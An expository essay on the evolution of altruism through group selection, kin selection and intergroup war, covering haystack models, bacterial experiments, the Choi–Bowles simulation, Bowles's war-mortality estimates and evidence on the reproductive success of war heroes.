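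*F*ST is also a measure of relatedness. In the table, 82% of an altruist's groupmates are altruists on average, compared with 18% of a selfish individual's, and the difference is again 0.64. The condition is therefore Hamilton's rule with groupmates as the relatives. For this reason many biologists regard group selection and kin selection as two ways of doing the same calculation. The group selection method compares groups and then individuals within them, and the kin selection method adds up an altruist's effects on itself and on carriers of the same gene. Both give the same answer about whether altruism spreads, but biologists still argue about which better describes the causes.

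### Mice in haystacks

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food. John Maynard Smith replied in 1964 with a model of mice living in haystacks. A single fertilised female founds each colony, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then the mice scatter, mate and found new colonies. He assumed that selfish mice completely take over any colony that contains them, but that a purely altruistic colony sends out more mice.

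In a simplified version, two founders chosen at random start each colony, offspring copy one parent, and an all-altruist colony sends out three times as many mice as any other. If altruists make up a share *x* of the founders, then *x*² of the colonies are purely altruistic, and the next generation's share is

*x*′ = 3*x*²/(3*x*² + 1 − *x*²)

This is larger than *x* only if altruists start above 50%. The threshold would be 25% if altruistic colonies sent out five times as many mice, but if they sent out only twice as many, altruists would decline at every frequency. With a single founder per colony, altruists would increase from any starting share. Maynard Smith concluded that the necessary conditions were too special for group selection to matter much.

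George Williams reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He accepted that group selection was possible but expected selection among individuals to outweigh it, because individuals die and reproduce much faster than whole groups do. He also warned against treating every benefit to a group as evidence of group selection. For example, a herd of deer may be fast only because each deer escapes predators by running.

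Some biologists returned to group selection in the 1970s. In 1975 Hamilton used the Price equation to divide selection into a part within groups and a part between groups, and David Sloan Wilson argued that temporary groups could be enough for group selection to favour altruists. Elliott Sober and Wilson later criticised the haystack model for assuming that altruists vanish from every mixed colony. If the mice scatter sooner, mixed colonies still contain some altruists, so altruists fare better in the model.

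Migration remained the main difficulty, because it makes groups more alike. Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, recalls that the geneticist Sewall Wright had guessed an *F*ST of about 0.02 for human groups. The benefit of helping would then have to be 50 times the loss to the helper. Bowles collected 13 estimates for hunter-gatherers, which ranged from 0.007 to 0.170 with a median of 0.076. At the median, a benefit 13 times the loss would be enough, which is still high for ordinary acts of help.

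### Simpson's paradox in bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, created the paradox in the laboratory. They engineered two strains of *E. coli* with an antibiotic-resistance gene. A signalling molecule that passes easily between cells switches this gene on. One strain, the producers, made the molecule, while the other relied on what the producers released. The producers also glowed green so the researchers could count them.

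Chuang and colleagues mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to all producers, and grew each culture in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers within the mixtures, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten cultures that contained both strains, the producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

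The researchers had chosen those proportions deliberately. To see whether chance could create enough variation between wells, they diluted a mixture until each of 288 wells received only a few cells. Producers gained only if each well had few enough founders, because wells with many founders were too similar. They then started with 10% producers and an average of two to three founders per well, and pooled and diluted the cells again after each round. Within five rounds, producers made up more than 95% of the population.

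These producers grew more slowly but did not die for the others. That may be why they could tolerate more founders per well than the self-destroying bacteria of Wen and colleagues, which needed fewer than about 1.5. Timing also mattered, because if the cultures had grown until they ran out of room, those with 20% producers would have become about as large as those with 80%, and Chuang and colleagues would have seen no paradox.

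### Altruism and hostility in a simulated war

Human groups can also run out of land. If each group in the table had enough land for exactly 1,000 people, both would return to that size, and the altruists' overall share would fall to 48.5%. The benefit of altruism would disappear, as it does when relatives compete for a fixed number of places. War could restore the benefit, because the winners can take the losers' land.

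Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, did not simply assume that groups fight. They simulated a population in which the willingness to fight had to evolve, and which *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025) describes as probably the most widely known model of its kind. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either hostile to outsiders ("parochial") or tolerant:

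| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Contributes to the group and fights for it | Contributes and trades with outsiders |
| Not an altruist | Provokes outsiders but will not fight | Trades with outsiders and contributes nothing |

The population consists of 20 groups, each with 26 members in a single generation, and a quarter of the members move to another group each generation. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02 for the whole group, so it gets back less than 0.001. If two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or up to 0.026.

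Meetings are more likely to be hostile when either group has many parochial members. The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, since evenly matched groups avoid fighting. With shares of 60% and 40%, for example, the probability is 20%. In a war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins in this example, half of the remaining losers also die, and children of the winning group replace the dead.

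In this model, neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone. Tolerant altruists start no wars, so their groups never benefit from having them. Parochial people who are not altruists give up trade but are not willing to fight. Together, the two traits can sustain each other, and the population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people are parochial altruists and about three-quarters of meetings are hostile. A change from one state to the other can take less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

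The fighters still make a sacrifice. Choi and Bowles calculated that a parochial altruist would have more children by changing type, even after accounting for their group's greater risk of defeat. The type survives through assortment. Wars mostly break out between unequal groups, so most of the people who gain from a victory are other parochial altruists. When groups are larger or migration is higher, groups become more alike and parochial altruists become rarer.

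War kills 3.6% of the simulated population per generation in the warlike state, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles took from archaeology and ethnography. This lower rate makes the mechanism more plausible, but they point out that nobody has found genes for these traits. They also think any conclusion about people today would have to account for learning, since teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

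### How large a sacrifice war could sustain

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, tried to determine whether real wars were deadly enough for competition between groups to favor altruists. He assembled 15 archaeological estimates of the share of adult deaths due to war and eight from studies of recent hunter-gatherers. Both sets averaged 14%. Individual estimates ranged from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46% at one burial site in Nubia, though another site nearby had only 3%.

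In Bowles's model, a group has a probability *k* in each generation of fighting a war that only one side survives. The winning group doubles in size and splits in two. Let *L* measure how strongly altruists affect the outcome. If *L* is 2, a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its enemy has a 60% chance of winning. In groups of *n* people, altruism can spread as long as it lowers the altruist's own fitness by less than

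2*kL* × [*F*ST/(1 − *F*ST) + 1/*n*]

Half of the groups that fight are destroyed, so *k* is twice the share of deaths due to war. The term 1/*n* is the altruist's own share of the benefit from a more likely victory. Only the rest is strictly a sacrifice, and it equals the limit for very large groups.

Bowles applied the formula to three peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where he had estimates of both war deaths and genetic differences (*F*ST = 0.04). With *L* = 2, the results are:

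| People | Deaths due to war | Largest cost, groups of 26 | Largest cost, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

These are substantial reductions in fitness. Without competition between groups, a 3% reduction would shrink altruists from 90% of a population to 10% in about 150 generations.

*L* is the least certain value in the calculation, since Bowles acknowledges that there is no way to estimate it for hunter-gatherers. Halving it halves every cost in the table. A brave group might win most of its battles, or numbers, surprise or terrain might matter so much more that courage made little difference.

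The frequency of war matters less than one might expect if battle is the only thing that makes altruism costly. Bowles considers warriors who have a 20% chance of dying in a war that their group wins, while their selfish companions all survive. If the group loses, everyone dies. Rare wars reduce both the warriors' risk and the group's benefit from having them, so *k* cancels out. In large groups, warriors spread if their chance of dying in a victorious war is less than

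4*L* × *F*ST/(1 − *F*ST)

With the Australian *F*ST, this limit is 33% if *L* = 2, so Bowles's warriors would spread, but only 8% if *L* = 0.5, so they would decline. The frequency of war determines how fast either change happens and whether war can support forms of altruism that are also costly in peacetime.

### Disputes over prehistoric war

Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, calls the role of war in human evolution one of the most contentious topics in the evolutionary sciences. Some researchers think war is ancient and probably shaped human evolution, while others think it is recent. According to Rusch and Störmer (2015), writing in the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator*, most anthropologists now accept that violent conflict between groups occurred throughout prehistory, but its frequency and intensity remain controversial.

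Estimates of war deaths based on skeletons can be too high or too low. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish evidence of violent death than its absence, and they cannot always distinguish a war victim from someone killed by a neighbour. But many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Bowles cites a study of arrow wounds treated by US Army surgeons during the Indian Wars, in which fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

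In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined killings in 21 mobile forager societies. They attributed more than half to people acting alone and classified most as homicides rather than war. If the same was true in prehistory, counting every violent death as a war death would exaggerate competition between groups.

The age of the evidence is a more serious limitation. None of the dated sites in Bowles's sample is more than about 16,000 years old, although our species is at least 200,000 years old. Bowles argues indirectly that war was also frequent in earlier periods. Forager populations can grow by more than 2% a year in peacetime, fast enough to double every 35 years, yet the human population barely grew between 120,000 and 20,000 years ago. Frequent war would help to explain this, but so would disease or famine.

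In *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, Lehmann and Feldman (2008) replaced the simulation of Choi and Bowles with equations in which groups of men try to conquer other groups. One gene makes men more likely to start a war, and another makes them braver in battle. Victory can bring more mates for the men, more territory for the women, or both. Lehmann and Feldman found that selection for the two traits could be substantial even in large groups.

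Their explanation is kin selection. Migration is limited, so the men who share in a victory are on average related to the men who died for it. A brave man's death also leaves one fewer competitor for his surviving relatives. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* (2017) highlights the same result, because average relatedness in a large group is low. This suggests that bravery could evolve because it aids conquest, without any general tendency to help one's group. It does not refute Choi and Bowles, whose fighters also need assortment.

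*The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann, 2011) extends the model to wars in which the victors take resources that temporarily support a larger population at home. The winners can then benefit even if the losing group survives, which seems more realistic for raids and border skirmishes than Bowles's all-or-nothing wars.

Newer work has not settled whether war made people altruistic. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* (2020) describes mixed evidence, from both small-scale and industrial societies, on whether altruism within groups occurs together with hostility between them. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) lists other possible origins of human cooperation, including the need to raise children and find food together. Those pressures could favour helpful people even without war, though they more easily explain why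 people share food than why they would die in battle.

### Whether war heroes leave fewer children

All of these models assume that brave men have fewer children than cautious men in the same group. In *Historical and experimental evidence of sexual selection for war heroism*, Rusch, Leunissen and van Vugt (2015) tested a theory that predicts brave men have more. They argue that bravery in battle signals strength and character, and that women prefer men who show it.

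One study looked at Second World War recipients of the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. After adjustment for year of birth, 123 recipients who survived the war had an average of 3.18 children, compared with 2.72 for 449 ordinary veterans. If heroism caused this 17% difference, it gave surviving heroes a reproductive advantage.

The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Rusch and colleagues discuss. They could not find the number of children for 75 of the 198 recipients who survived the war. They also did not know when the children were born, so some may have been born before the heroic act. The ordinary veterans came from an online database of obituaries, and the researchers chose those with the most biographical detail. Childless men may be less likely to have an obituary, but among fathers alone, recipients still had more children on average (3.37, compared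 with 2.97 for ordinary veterans).

Leaving out the dead matters far more. Of the 464 recipients, 266 did not survive the war. If none of them had children, all recipients averaged about 1.4 children, half the average for ordinary veterans. Some of the dead were surely fathers, but the 266 would have needed to average about 2.3 children to close the gap, even allowing for the roughly 2.5% of American service members who died in the war. That is implausible for such young men, because the privates and corporals in Rusch and Störmer's data on four wars were 22 to 23 years old on average.

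Using medal recipients distorts this estimate, because their death rate is probably higher than that of brave soldiers in general. Officials may be more inclined to award the medal when a man has died, and many brave men who survived presumably never received one. By Rusch and colleagues' figures, the survivors' reproductive gains would outweigh the deaths if heroism killed fewer than about one in seven of the men who attempted it, but nobody knows the true proportion.

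The same problem affects evidence from small-scale societies. Rusch and colleagues cite Napoleon Chagnon's finding that Yanomami men in the Amazon who had killed someone had more wives and children than other men, and a similar finding for the Nyangatom of East Africa. If researchers count only living warriors, they leave out those who died before having a family. Other researchers have questioned whether Chagnon's result holds elsewhere.

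Rusch and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether heroism itself attracts women. In the first, 92 female students in Britain read about a soldier called John. Their average interest in him, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.9 if he had never been to war, 4.1 if he had fought and 4.9 if he had also won a medal for bravery. In the second, with 340 Dutch students, a medal earned in a war zone made male soldiers more attractive to women, but one earned in a disaster area did not. Medals did not make female soldiers more attractive to men. John comes home safely in every version in which he goes to war, so the first experiment measures the reward for surviving but not the risk of being killed.

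Some acts are too dangerous for this reward to explain. Rusch and Störmer identified 143 recipients from the two World Wars, Korea and Vietnam who had used their bodies to shield comrades from a grenade or another explosive. Only 19 survived. For such acts not to reduce a man's expected number of children, the survivors would need 7.5 times as many children as other men.

Rusch and Störmer suggest that these men's minds treated their comrades as brothers, which our ancestors' companions in battle often were. Marines made up 42% of the 143 but only 19% of all recipients in the four wars, perhaps because hard training together creates strong bonds. About 53% of the grenade cases happened in defence, compared with 38% of other heroic acts. Rusch and Störmer admit there are simpler explanations for part of this pattern, such as attackers throwing more grenades and defenders having less room to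 escape. If their theory is right, the deaths do not help the men's own genes today, because the comrades they save are usually unrelated.

### Rewards for survivors and for the families of the dead

A group can reduce the reproductive disadvantage of bravery by rewarding it. To make up for the deaths, the survivors of an act that kills one in ten of those who attempt it need 11% more children than other men, or twice as many if it kills half. In one version of Choi and Bowles's simulation, victorious fighters father children with the surviving members of the losing group, and parochial altruism does even better than in the version described above.

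Sharing can reduce an altruist's disadvantage even if nobody identifies who the altruists are. Bowles (2006) considers groups whose members pool a fraction *t* of what they gain and divide it equally, which lowers the disadvantage from *c* to (1 − *t*)*c*. Bowles draws on studies of food-sharing among foragers to take two-thirds as a plausible value of *t*, which would cut the disadvantage to a third of *c*. But sharing compensates better for lost food than for a lost life, because people who die can't use their share.

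When a man dies in battle, his tribe can still support his children. Suppose that a man has three young children and would have two more if he lived, and that each child of a living father has an 80% chance of growing up. If he survives, he can expect four adult children. If he dies and his orphans' chances fall to 60%, he can expect only 1.8, a loss of 2.2. If the tribe supports the orphans well enough to keep their chances at 80%, the loss falls to 1.6. Even if all three were certain to grow up, he would still lose one, because supporting them does not replace the two children he would have had.

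The payments for a childless man of 21 would have to go to his parents, brothers and sisters. A niece or nephew is half as closely related to him as his own child would be, so replacing the 2.72 children of an average veteran would take more than five nieces and nephews who would not have lived without the payments.

Someone also has to support the orphans. If a hundred families support three orphans, each gives up very little, so selection against contributing is much weaker than selection against dying in battle. Still, a family that contributes nothing has a small advantage unless the others penalise it.

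If rewards fully compensated brave fighters, bravery would be mutually beneficial rather than altruistic, and selection could maintain it within a single tribe. Partial compensation would reduce the disadvantage that competition between tribes has to overcome. For the Anbara in very large groups, a 3% loss of fitness is twice the maximum at which bravery could spread under Bowles's formula. If rewards made up two-thirds of that loss, the remaining 1% would be low enough for bravery to spread.
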